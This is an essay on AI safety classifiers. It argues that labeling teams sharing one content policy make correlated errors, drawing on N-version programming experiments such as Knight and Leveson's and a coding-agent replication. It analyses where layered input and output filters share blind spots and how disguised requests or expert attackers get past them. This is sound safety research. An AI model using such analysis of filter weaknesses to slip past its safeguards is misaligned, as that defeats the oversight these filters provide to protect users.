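# One content policy behind several labeling teams: shared errors in safety data and the case for independent guidelines

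## How a policy becomes safety labels, and the comparison with software

An AI safety classifier is a program that sorts text, usually a message to an AI model or the model's reply, as harmful or acceptable. Most classifiers learn from examples that people or other models have labeled. A developer may divide the labeling between separate teams, hoping that they will make different mistakes, but the teams often work from one document that defines harm. In the late 1970s, software engineers began using a similar arrangement, in which several teams wrote the same program from one specification, on the theory that programs written separately would fail independently. Their results bear on how much safety a developer gains from a second labeling team, and on whether a second document would add more.

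### From policy to classifier

Labels start from a harm taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories such as threats, self-harm and fraud. A content policy, such as the usage policy a company publishes for its customers, then defines which content is allowed. Neither text is usually detailed enough to decide individual cases, so someone derives a labeling guideline from them, with the definitions, exceptions and examples that a labeler applies to each item. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical layout, with a definition of the harm, a statement of what violates the rule, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.

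Suppose a chatbot user writes, "My old landlord won't return my deposit. Write him a message that will scare him into paying." The developer's taxonomy lists threats as a category, and its content policy forbids content that threatens a real person with violence. The labeling guideline defines a threat as a statement of intent to injure an identifiable person, and it exempts fiction and lawful warnings such as a court claim. The labeler sees no mention of injury in the request, considers that a lawsuit could also scare a landlord, and records "acceptable". The text and its label are added to a dataset with thousands of others. An engineer trains a classifier on the dataset, and the classifier is then used to label requests that no labeler has seen.

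The labeler in this story had little freedom by design. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion. Policy writers try to give reviewers rules that leave as little as possible to personal judgment, with instructions on when to escalate a case. Machine learning models then learn to predict what those reviewers would decide. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes a company that teaches its reviewers the policies and the reasons behind them, and periodically checks that they apply the policies consistently. These checks can identify reviewers who stray from the policy, but they can't detect a fault in a policy that everyone follows.

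The classifier at the end of the chain gets even less information about the reasons. In the traditional method, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from how the texts labeled unsafe resemble each other and differ from those labeled safe. Our landlord request teaches it that frightening a landlord is fine, but not why.

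Newer methods still start from a written policy but change the steps that follow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that reads the policy when it judges content, although OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose training data come from a "constitution", a written set of rules about harmful and harmless content. A pipeline turned those rules into about 1.26 million labeled prompts, nearly half of them harmless prompts placed close to one of the constitution's boundaries. Because people did not label these prompts one by one, the constitution has even more influence on the labels than a guideline would. For *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, four different language models labeled the data, all using the same prompt, which contained the safety policy.

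### Two teams and one policy

The rest of the argument uses an example in which a developer wants two filters around its chatbot. One checks each request before it reaches the model, and the other checks each answer before it reaches the user. Team A labels requests to train the first filter, and Team B labels answers to train the second. The teams do not talk to each other, but both receive the same content policy and labeling guideline. The case of the landlord's tenant therefore appears in both datasets, as a request labeled by Team A and as the model's answer labeled by Team B.

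Filtering both inputs and outputs is common practice. OpenAI describes layers of protection on both and calls the approach "defense in depth". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier, both trained on data that a model generated from a written constitution.

The example assumes two teams, which is reasonable because requests and answers are different kinds of text and can deserve different labels. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety dataset and classifier, used three annotators, who worked from guidelines with illustrative examples and judged questions separately from answers. This kept the classifier's input simple, and it meant that a question could belong to a hazard category while its answer, such as a refusal, belonged to none. *Aegis2.0* (2025) had safety labels for whole dialogues and added labels for single responses by majority vote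 of three language models.

Using separate teams also makes the two filters less likely to share errors, because the teams have different leads and habits. The answer filter is useful when it catches harmful exchanges that the request filter has let through. If one team labels both datasets, any misunderstanding within that team affects both filters. For example, if the team's lead tells everybody that a threat only counts when it mentions a weapon, the answer filter will tend to miss the same threats as the request filter.

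Developers already use a small version of the idea within a single team. For *TWGuard* (2026), a filter built for one local linguistic context, at least two annotators labeled every sample independently and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. This procedure works when only one annotator makes a mistake, but when both make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so nobody discusses the item.

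The teams share a policy mainly because the developer wants one rule. Users would find it odd if the request filter allowed a warning about a lawsuit but the answer filter deleted the letter that contained it. N-version programming, the software technique described below, has the same requirement. All the versions have to do the same job, so the teams need a common requirements document to start from, as Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

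### What independence would buy

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority output as correct. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that Chen and Avizienis proposed the method as a software analog of redundant hardware components. A spare pump helps when the first one wears out, but a copy of a program has the same bugs as the original, which is why the method uses separate teams.

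Engineers used the technique in real machines early on. Knight and Leveson mention the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on different microprocessors and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. They also mention railway signaling around Gothenburg, where any difference between two programs turned the lights red. The Gothenburg system is closest to the arrangement with Teams A and B, because either the request filter or the answer filter can stop an exchange without a vote. A harmful exchange reaches the user only if both filters miss it.

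How much the second version helps depends on whether the two fail together. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, separates a modest assumption from a strong one. The modest assumption is that teams working apart will produce different faults, which makes joint failures less likely. The strong assumption is failure independence, under which the chance that both programs fail on an input is simply the product of their separate chances:

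P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If two programs fail independently, learning that program A has failed on some input tells you nothing about whether program B has failed on it too. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes a passage in which Avizienis calls it the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach that independent programming efforts should make similar errors rare. He did not say how rare, but the product rule gives a specific rate, so people could test it.

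The same rule applies to the labeling teams. If two teams each mislabel 5% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the items, or 0.25%. Out of 100,000 items, each team gets 5,000 wrong, but they are wrong together on only 250. Adding a third independent team and taking a majority vote would leave 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725% of items wrong. The pair does better because a single correct objection is enough to stop an exchange, but it also blocks more harmless exchanges. If each filter independently flags 5% of harmless exchanges, the two together block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of them.

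All of this changes if the errors are not independent, and the 5% figures cannot tell anyone whether they are. Two teams that are each wrong on 5,000 items could overlap on none of them or on all 5,000. Bishop reports a convenient measure from an experiment with reactor protection software, the dependency factor:

D = P(both wrong) / (P(A wrong) × P(B wrong))

An overlap of 250 items gives D = 1, which is independence. An overlap of 1,000 gives D = 4. An overlap of 5,000 gives D = 20, which means the second team has caught nothing that the first one missed. D can also be below 1, which is better than independence because the teams tend to make errors on different items. A developer who measures each team's accuracy separately, finds 95% for both, and multiplies the error rates has assumed that D = 1 without measuring how many of the first team's errors the second team catches.

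Experiments on software have contradicted the strong assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson rejected it for the 27 programs in their 1986 experiment, and it has failed again for programs written by language models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three and five versions improved reliability, but by only 43% and 44% of the gain that independence would have given, and by less than 30% of it when all the versions came from one model.

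### How far the comparison holds

The parts line up as follows.

| In N-version programming | In safety labeling | For Teams A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Content policy and labeling guideline together | The one policy and guideline that both teams receive |
| Program version | Labeled dataset, and the classifier trained on it | A's labeled requests, B's labeled answers |
| Input | Item | The tenant's exchange with the chatbot |
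| Failure | Wrong label | "Acceptable" on a harmful text, or the reverse |
| Several versions failing on one input | Coincident error | Both teams wrong about the same exchange |

From here on, "specification" means the document that states what a program must do or, in labeling, the policy and the guideline together.

The comparison with software is weakest on what counts as an error. Knight and Leveson decided whether a program had failed by comparing its output with that of a 28th program, the "gold program", which other researchers had written for an earlier experiment on the same problem and run on several million test cases. Knight and Leveson admitted that all 28 programs might conceivably share a fault, but added that this would only strengthen their finding. Labeling has no gold program, so errors are counted against a reference label, which somebody decides to treat as correct under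 a standard that somebody chose. Chakrabarti and colleagues note in their evaluation of moderation models that the same text can rightly get different labels under different policies, so one cannot assume it has a single correct label. A 5% error rate therefore measures how often labels depart from a chosen standard, and it can change when the standard does, even if the labels being checked stay the same.

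Another difference is that program versions receive identical inputs, while Team A sees requests and Team B sees answers. To count coincident errors, the developer has to either treat the whole exchange as the item or give both teams a common sample to label as a test. The common sample gives a cleaner comparison. Treating the whole exchange as the item is closer to how the filters are used, but it needs some care, because Team A makes no mistake when it passes an innocent request that happens to draw a harmful answer.

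Labels also carry much less information than program outputs. Each program in Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 241 results for every test case, so two faulty programs could be wrong in many different ways, and comparing them could expose the errors. When the only labels are "harmful" and "acceptable", two teams that both mislabel an item always agree. Knight and Leveson criticized some earlier experimenters for treating agreement between two versions as proof of correctness, since they could have missed common errors. With two-valued labels, comparing two teams' answers misses every error they share.

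Finally, a program runs as written, but a content policy is applied by a classifier trained on labels. This probably makes shared errors matter more. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can average out scattered mistakes, because similar items with correct labels outnumber them. When every labeler makes the same mistake on the same kind of item, the data contain no correct labels for those items, and the classifier learns the error as part of the rule.

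These differences affect how to count coincident errors more than they affect the basic arrangement, in which people who work separately follow the same text. Teams A and B would make some of their shared errors under any text, because certain items are hard for everybody. Others come from ambiguity, where the wording supports more than one reading or doesn't cover a case. Still others come from policy mistakes, where a clear instruction gives the wrong result for the harm it is meant to address. If the developer gave each team its own guideline, written by separate authors who never saw each other's drafts, which of these errors would the teams stop sharing?

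## What labeling teams share when they share a policy

The effect of a second guideline on Teams A and B depends on what they would still share. "Sharing a policy" can describe different arrangements. Two teams may read the same policy but write their own instructions from it, or they may have separate instructions but the same trainer. Each arrangement leaves the teams with a different set of shared errors.

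### Levels of sharing

The content policy is one of several places where people decide what counts as harm. Before anyone writes it, the people in charge have an idea of the harm they want to prevent. The taxonomy, the policy and the guideline put that idea into words, and labelers learn the guideline from worked examples and quizzes. Labelers ask their lead about cases that puzzle them, and when two labelers still disagree, someone with more authority picks the label. The table gives one possible error at each level, using threats a tenant might send to a landlord.

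| What the teams share | An error there | What it does to Teams A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of the harm | The developer's staff think of threats as something strangers send | Every later document describes strangers, and both teams are slow to recognize threats between people who know each other |
| Harm taxonomy | No category covers blackmail | Labelers in both teams have nowhere to put a blackmail letter, so they pass it or stretch another category |
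| Content policy | The policy forbids only threats of violence | Both teams pass a threat to get the landlord fired, and both are following the policy correctly |
| Labeling guideline | The guideline exempts any message that mentions a court | Both teams pass "See you in court, if you live that long" |
| Worked examples and quizzes | The answer key marks "You'll regret this" as acceptable | Both teams learn to pass vague threats, and a labeler who objects fails the quiz |
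| Answers to labelers' questions | A lead replies that "I know where you live" is merely a statement of fact | Both teams pass the phrase from the day they get the reply |
| People who settle disputes | One person decides contested items for both teams and assumes that angry tenants are joking | Contested threats end up as "acceptable" in both datasets, even where a labeler had caught them |

An error in one item on this list generally carries into the items below it. If each team writes its own guideline from a policy that forbids only threats of violence, the guidelines will probably differ in their examples and exceptions, but each, if faithful to the policy, would still allow the threat to get the landlord fired. A wrong quiz answer does less damage, because it affects only the teams that take that quiz and only the kind of item it covers. A developer can therefore find what two teams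 have in common by looking for the point where their documents branch. The teams share everything above that point, including any errors.

Shared staff can also link teams that have separate documents. If one lead answers questions from both teams, they will tend to interpret their guidelines in similar ways. The person who settles disputes matters even more, because the developer may use that person's decisions as reference labels. An error that both teams learned from this person would then count as correct in both teams' accuracy figures.

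Labelers can share a lot of guidance without looking at each other's work, as NVIDIA's documentation of *Aegis2.0* shows. Twelve annotators labeled the conversations, with at least three annotations per item. They were told to correct only their own labels and avoid looking at anyone else's, but they used the same regularly updated FAQ sheet and attended mandatory group training about every two weeks, where the project leads went through common discrepancies. The leads also rechecked at least 15% of finished items and sent each annotator corrections with brief explanations. Agreement between annotators was about 74%.

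These practices make sense if the aim is consistency, but the audits would also spread any misunderstanding the leads had. Annotators could mark an unclear case "Needs Caution", and the developers later counted all such cases as safe for every experiment in the paper.

The same project also let labelers help correct the taxonomy. Annotators who found something harmful that fitted no category could choose "Other" and describe it, and the developers turned these descriptions into nine additional categories. This process can fill a gap in a taxonomy when labelers notice the harm, but not when they have the same blind spot as the people who wrote the taxonomy.

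### One taxonomy behind many classifiers

The most widely borrowed taxonomy in the recent literature comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot prompts that invite dangerous or illegal answers and grades it by how many of its answers break the rules. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark's assessment standard, which defines 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to specialized advice, and eight principles for judging responses. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* page lists user personas, the taxonomy and the evaluation guidelines as parts of that standard.

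MLCommons divided the work among five companies. Three wrote roughly equal shares of the benchmark's 24,000 prompts, half of which are for practice and half for official grading. The other two supplied the human labels used to fine-tune the models that grade responses. Three raters judged each sampled response, and a majority vote decided the label. An outside observer could conclude from the number of companies and raters that the labels had plenty of independent checks.

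However, they all apply the same standard. Ghosh and colleagues call it paramount that every annotator follow the same rules, and they offer the principles partly to reduce variation among annotators. Raters must set aside their personal views and apply only the policy. They also learn to treat truly ambiguous content as benign, though they should flag a borderline case when they can't decide. If an ambiguous response is harmful, raters at both companies will tend to mislabel it as benign, and the majority vote will confirm the error.

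The prompt suppliers had a shared gap of this kind, which MLCommons left on purpose. All three wrote for the same two personas, a naive user who asks for harmful help directly and a "knowledgeable" user who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None was asked to write prompts for an expert attacker who adapts to the chatbot's replies. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker would get unsafe answers at a substantially higher rate. A fourth supplier with the same brief would presumably have left out the expert attacker too.

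Some of what the teams share predates the written rules. A global, multilingual team wrote the standard's prompts and evaluator guidelines, but in American English and in line with US cultural norms. The process had no public comment period. The plan was to enforce the same safety policies in every supported language. MLCommons added French in version 1.1, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). If the plan held, French and American prompt writers now start from the same idea of harm.

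Meta then adopted the taxonomy for Llama Guard, its series of safety classifiers. *Llama Guard 3 8B* and *Llama Guard 4 12B* are both aligned to the MLCommons hazards, and the card for the smaller *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists 13 categories based on the same source. MLCommons also adapted Llama Guard to its taxonomy and used it to grade responses in an early version of the benchmark, as AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports.

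Other projects built on both. *Aegis2.0* chose its core categories from those that overlapped with Llama Guard, the MLCommons benchmark, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API. Shaona Ghosh of NVIDIA is the first author of both the AILuminate and Aegis2.0 papers. *PL-Guard*'s Polish annotators used Llama Guard's category definitions and started from labels that Llama Guard had produced. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) used AILuminate's 12 hazards as the base for a small classifier so that its results could be compared with those of other filters on the same scale.

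A common taxonomy doesn't guarantee a common policy, though. Meta's definition of violent crimes in the Llama Guard 4 card is almost word for word the one in AILuminate, but other definitions differ:

- AILuminate accepts financial, medical or legal advice that comes with a disclaimer. Meta defines the violation as containing such advice, with no exception for disclaimers.
- Meta lists prostitution among sex-related crimes, while AILuminate's list has sex trafficking and sexual assault but not prostitution.
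- False information about how to vote has its own category in Llama Guard 4. AILuminate places electoral matters under specialized advice and asks annotators to check for a disclaimer, not for accuracy.

A chatbot answer that recommends a dose of ibuprofen and tells the user to ask a doctor is acceptable under AILuminate but violates Meta's definition on a literal reading. Two classifiers could therefore disagree about it without either team of labelers having made a mistake. The two documents are closer on the landlord request, since both list intimidation beside threats. A labeler using either one would have more reason to stop at "scare him into paying" than Team A's labeler, whose guideline mentions only injury.

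Developers sometimes remove differences between specifications on purpose. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets, which used different names for similar violations and sometimes had no categories. It merged the categories into 15, putting hate speech and discrimination in one category because they often occurred together. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then relabeled everything under the new list. The three models share one account of what harm is, where the original datasets had several. When the 15 categories describe an item badly, all three models work from the same bad description.

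Shared standards can also enter through the choice of labelers. For its response labels, *Aegis2.0* tested combinations of language models and prompts and kept the three-model combination whose labels best matched those of WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute Ai2 that couldn't be used directly because of its license. The three models vote separately, but this selection method favors models that make WildGuard's mistakes over models that would have corrected them.

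Later projects reuse existing labels. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained classifiers on two existing datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. The researchers gave a large language model each conversation with its taxonomy and existing label, and told it to explain why the conversation was harmful or harmless. They filtered the explanations for quality, but the instruction presents each label as correct, so a mislabeled item comes with an argument for the wrong answer.

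### One text behind several safeguards

Sharing goes furthest when a developer uses one written standard for several layers of the same system. OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models the company's safety policies directly. It also has an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that applies safety policies to content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. Each layer can catch something that another missed, such as a disguised request that gets past the main model but not Safety Reasoner. But if the policy writers never thought of a harm, the main model hasn't learned to refuse it and Safety Reasoner has no rule against it.

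OpenAI doesn't claim that every layer uses the same policy text. When it launches a model, it often starts Safety Reasoner on stricter policies and adjusts them later, so the versions may differ for a while. It trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. If the same experts also labeled the data OpenAI uses to score its classifiers, the experts' mistakes would appear in both the tool and its test, but OpenAI doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they did.

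*HaloGuard 1.0* explicitly links training and testing through its constitution, which it calls the "source of truth". The developers fixed the constitution before generating any data, then used its categories to generate, balance, audit and evaluate the training data. The constitution also lists legitimate contexts that the filter should leave alone, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. If it omitted disputes between tenants and landlords, the generated data would contain few harmless angry letters about them, the filter would probably block too many such letters, and an audit based on the constitution would miss the gap.

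Filters that are built differently can still share a policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an input filter that gives its verdict as the next word of a text, the way a language model normally produces output. The output filter has an added component that returns a score, which makes it easier to judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. This design scored somewhat worse in the researchers' tests, but they accepted that to allow streaming. Because of these differences, the two filters may make mistakes on different sentences. But their training data came from one constitution, so a category missing from it would be missing for both.

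Llama Guard 4 is an even closer pairing, because the same model can check both requests and answers. Meta writes that using it on both sides gives additional security, but doesn't report how much. In Meta's English test, the model caught 69% of violating answers, averaged over the hazard categories, so it missed 31%. If it missed the same share of harmful requests, and the two kinds of miss were independent, about 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.6% of harmful exchanges would get past both checks. If the misses overlapped completely, 31% would. The real figure should be below 31%, because the request and the answer are different texts. But both checks use the same policy, training data and weights, so I see little reason to expect anything near 9.6%.

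### Classifiers that read the policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues compare eleven moderation systems in a table. Six, including WildGuard, OpenAI's omni-moderation and Google's ShieldGemma, apply predefined policies. STAND-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian take a policy as part of the prompt. Llama Guard 4 lies in between, since developers can adjust it through the prompt. They describe GuardReasoner as limited to the data its developers synthesized for training.

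Reading the policy at run time removes several levels of sharing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard as working from whatever policy a developer provides, so nobody has to label examples for each new policy, take quizzes on it, or ask a lead about it. A mistake in the text affects every verdict at once, and so does correcting it. With a traditional classifier, the developer would have to relabel the affected examples and retrain.

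This also makes a second guideline cheap to try. The developer in our example could give one text to the model that checks requests and another to the model that checks answers, without hiring anyone to label new data. If both filters ran on the same model, however, they would still have that model's habits of reading in common. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that a vague policy, such as a ban on offensive content about protected groups, lets a model fall back on general cultural associations about what is offensive. The model then supplies the idea of the harm itself, and two vague policies could get much the same reading. (The CoPE team looked for such passages by having a model label the same content under two wordings of each policy.)

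Llama Guard's users can make their filters partly independent of each other. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation, developers can change the model's behavior by writing their own category descriptions into the prompt. Two companies could therefore give their filters different descriptions of threats, but both filters would still have learned from the same examples, which came from Meta's labelers and data sources. Where a company's description is unclear, that training probably determines the outcome.

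### What outsiders cannot check

Most of the documents in this chain are private. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines their raters received, or give only a minimal instruction such as "label hate speech". They wanted outside datasets for seven areas of harm but found ones with disclosed guidelines for only two, hate speech and toxicity. Platforms rarely release the test sets they use on their own systems. Even when a taxonomy is public, the data used to set the enforcement threshold may not be.

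MLCommons publishes its assessment standard but keeps the official prompts, the choice of evaluator models, their fine-tuning data and the rule for combining their votes confidential. It has a good reason, because a developer who had the evaluators could use them as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe chatbot. But Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama Guard, among other models, as an evaluator, and outsiders can't tell whether a version of it was chosen. If it was, a chatbot that uses Llama Guard as its filter would be graded in part by a version of the same model, and the filter and the grader could miss the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues name evaluator error as the largest source of error they have observed, and they list clearer annotation guidelines among the improvements they need.

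For Llama Guard 4, Meta publishes the category definitions and outlines the training data, but the model card contains no labeling guideline, and the test set is in-house. Meta also omits comparisons with competitors' classifiers because, it says, those models follow different policies. That is a fair reason, but it leaves buyers no way to learn whether a competitor's filter would catch what Llama Guard misses. The *Aegis2.0* paper discloses more, including the step-by-step instructions for annotators and a description of the audits and training sessions.

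An outsider can still run two openly released classifiers on the same thousand messages and count how often they agree. To compute the dependency factor D, the outsider also needs reference labels made to a stated standard. If the classifiers disagree about the tenant's letter, one of them may be wrong, or their policies may differ, as with the ibuprofen answer. If both pass a letter that is clearly a threat, the labelers may have separately misjudged a difficult text, or they may have followed the same wrong sentence in a guideline that neither developer has published.

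## Hard parts of a clear specification

Two teams can make the same mistake even when the text they share is clear and correct. The best evidence is a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers and counted how often their programs failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson considered and rejected the explanation that the shared specification was to blame, though later writers often suggest it.

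### Twenty-seven programs

The programmers were students in graduate and senior-level classes, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They wrote part of an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 points from a radar track, checked 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The specification defined what to compute and left the method to the programmer.

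Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project. Students emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each student got 15 sample inputs with the expected outputs. A finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them. The programs that passed ran on one million random inputs, which Knight and Leveson equated with about 20 years of operational use.

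Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, a blog post by Derek Jones. Knight and Leveson tested the difference by taking each program's failure rate from its own results and calculating the probability P that two or more programs would fail on one input if they failed independently:

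P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one does, n is the number of inputs, one million, and K is 1,255. If the programs fail independently, z should be close to 0. Any value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% confidence level, and z was 100.51.

Having the same teachers doesn't explain all the shared mistakes, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program, which failed on 936 in all, failed on every one of those 323. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.3 inputs. The dependency factor D, which is 1 under independence, is more than 1,000 for this pair.

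Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They offered two explanations, which could both be true. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. Compilers and tests may also catch the random slips but miss the misconceptions that many people share. At least one slip got through, though. A programmer typed *i* where *j* belonged in a list of coordinates, and the program passed its 200 tests and then failed on 1,297 inputs.

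### Two shared mistakes

Four programmers made the first mistake. Some conditions ask whether the angle formed by three points is below a limit. With exact numbers, a programmer who has already calculated the cosine can skip a step by comparing cosines instead of angles, because the cosine falls steadily as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees. But the specification told programmers to compare numbers to only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes.

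Suppose the limit is 179.97 degrees and the angle is 179.95. Six digits are enough to show that the angle is below the limit. But the cosines are −0.99999986 and −0.99999962, which are the same to six digits, so a program that compares cosines treats the two angles as equal and gets the condition wrong. This mistake made the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times each. They failed on the same input eight times, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their failures were independent.

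The second mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is zero if that point is at one end and 180 degrees if it lies between the others. More than one programmer checked for zero and forgot 180. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on only 37 because the rest of its code was different. The first program also failed on all 37.

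### Was the specification to blame?

Knight and Leveson wrote that the shared faults were subtle and that, in their opinion, "none involve ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification". They had reason to be confident, because they had rewritten the specification in light of an earlier experiment in which the Research Triangle Institute used the same problem with three programs and ran into unexpected ambiguities.

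This is the opinion of the people who prepared the text, based on a preliminary analysis of the faults, but their two examples support it. The instruction to compare numbers to six digits is clear, and a straight line has both cases however the specification describes it. The 1986 result shows that shared errors can remain after someone has cleaned up the wording. It shouldn't be taken as typical, though, because Bishop's review found that ambiguities and omissions were an important source of shared faults in N-version software.

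Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced each program's failures to the underlying faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which the researchers took as a sign that parts of the problem were harder than others. (Eckhardt and Lee had expressed the varying difficulty of inputs in a formula in 1985.) Other errors seemed unrelated, but the programs still failed on the same inputs because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution.

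Suppose, for example, that three radar points lie almost on a straight line. One programmer's circle formula divides by the area of the triangle they form, which is close to zero, and produces a very wrong radius. Another programmer gets circles right but mishandles angles close to 180 degrees. The mistakes are different, but both programs fail on that track.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study by Knight and Paul Ammann that mapped where some of the programs failed. They varied two coordinates of an input over a fine grid, held the rest fixed, and marked the points where the program was wrong. The wrong answers formed patches with no correct answers inside, at the resolution they used. The patches varied enormously in size, and the larger of the two they printed covered about 40 billion times the area of the other. A test input that only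 comes close to a small patch will not trigger the failure.

Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such failures. If they are right, a developer can't expect much from giving two labeling teams different software, offices or shift patterns.

### The critics

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, disputed the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether a better process would have removed the shared faults.

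Avizienis called the students' programming process casual and conjectured that rigorous use of his own method would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, lower than any failure rate published from the UCLA experiments. They also noted that nobody had run a controlled experiment to show that a different method would reduce correlated failures.

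Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were inadequate for such software, but said the 200 tests were only an entry check, since the programmers had already tested their own work. They doubted that more testing would have helped much. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found in a separate study that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, because test writers are likely to overlook the same cases as programmers.

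The critics also had evidence from an experiment at UCLA, in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that faults don't have to be identical to make programs fail together, and that the UCLA researchers hadn't reported how often failures coincided. They also thought the 64-page UCLA specification, which prescribed many of the algorithms, made the programs so alike that checking them against each other would naturally turn up few identical faults.

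Another objection matters less for labeling than for software. Knight and Leveson counted programs as failing together even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers are similar enough to win the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce a result has also failed. The objection doesn't apply to two-valued labels, because wrong labels on the same item always match.

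Students writing a few hundred lines of code are a limited test, as the critics said and Knight and Leveson acknowledged. But one of the Irvine programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and the failures of that person's program were correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had no professional experience. A later NASA experiment is harder to dismiss. It tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and the team, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

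### Coding agents and the same specification

In June 2026, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct code on their own. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave 23 models the original specification word for word and asked each to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, 12 produced no usable program file, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

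The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven programs were right on every input. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

The difference between 429 and 115 understates how much the failures overlap. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often have failed alongside others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The overlap is clearer within one language. The 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when fewer than three would be expected if they failed independently. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 faulty programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and most of these pairs came from different agents. In a NASA paper on errors in aerospace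 software, Prokop quotes Brilliant and colleagues as expecting different programming languages to make little difference to such faults, and the replication supports this.

The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419.

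The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to that maximum of 419. Voting removed nearly all the errors that only one program made, and hardly any that two or three members shared. The results roughly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of those 18 would then fail on all 419, and the average over all groups would be 130.96, compared with the 130.99 the researchers report.

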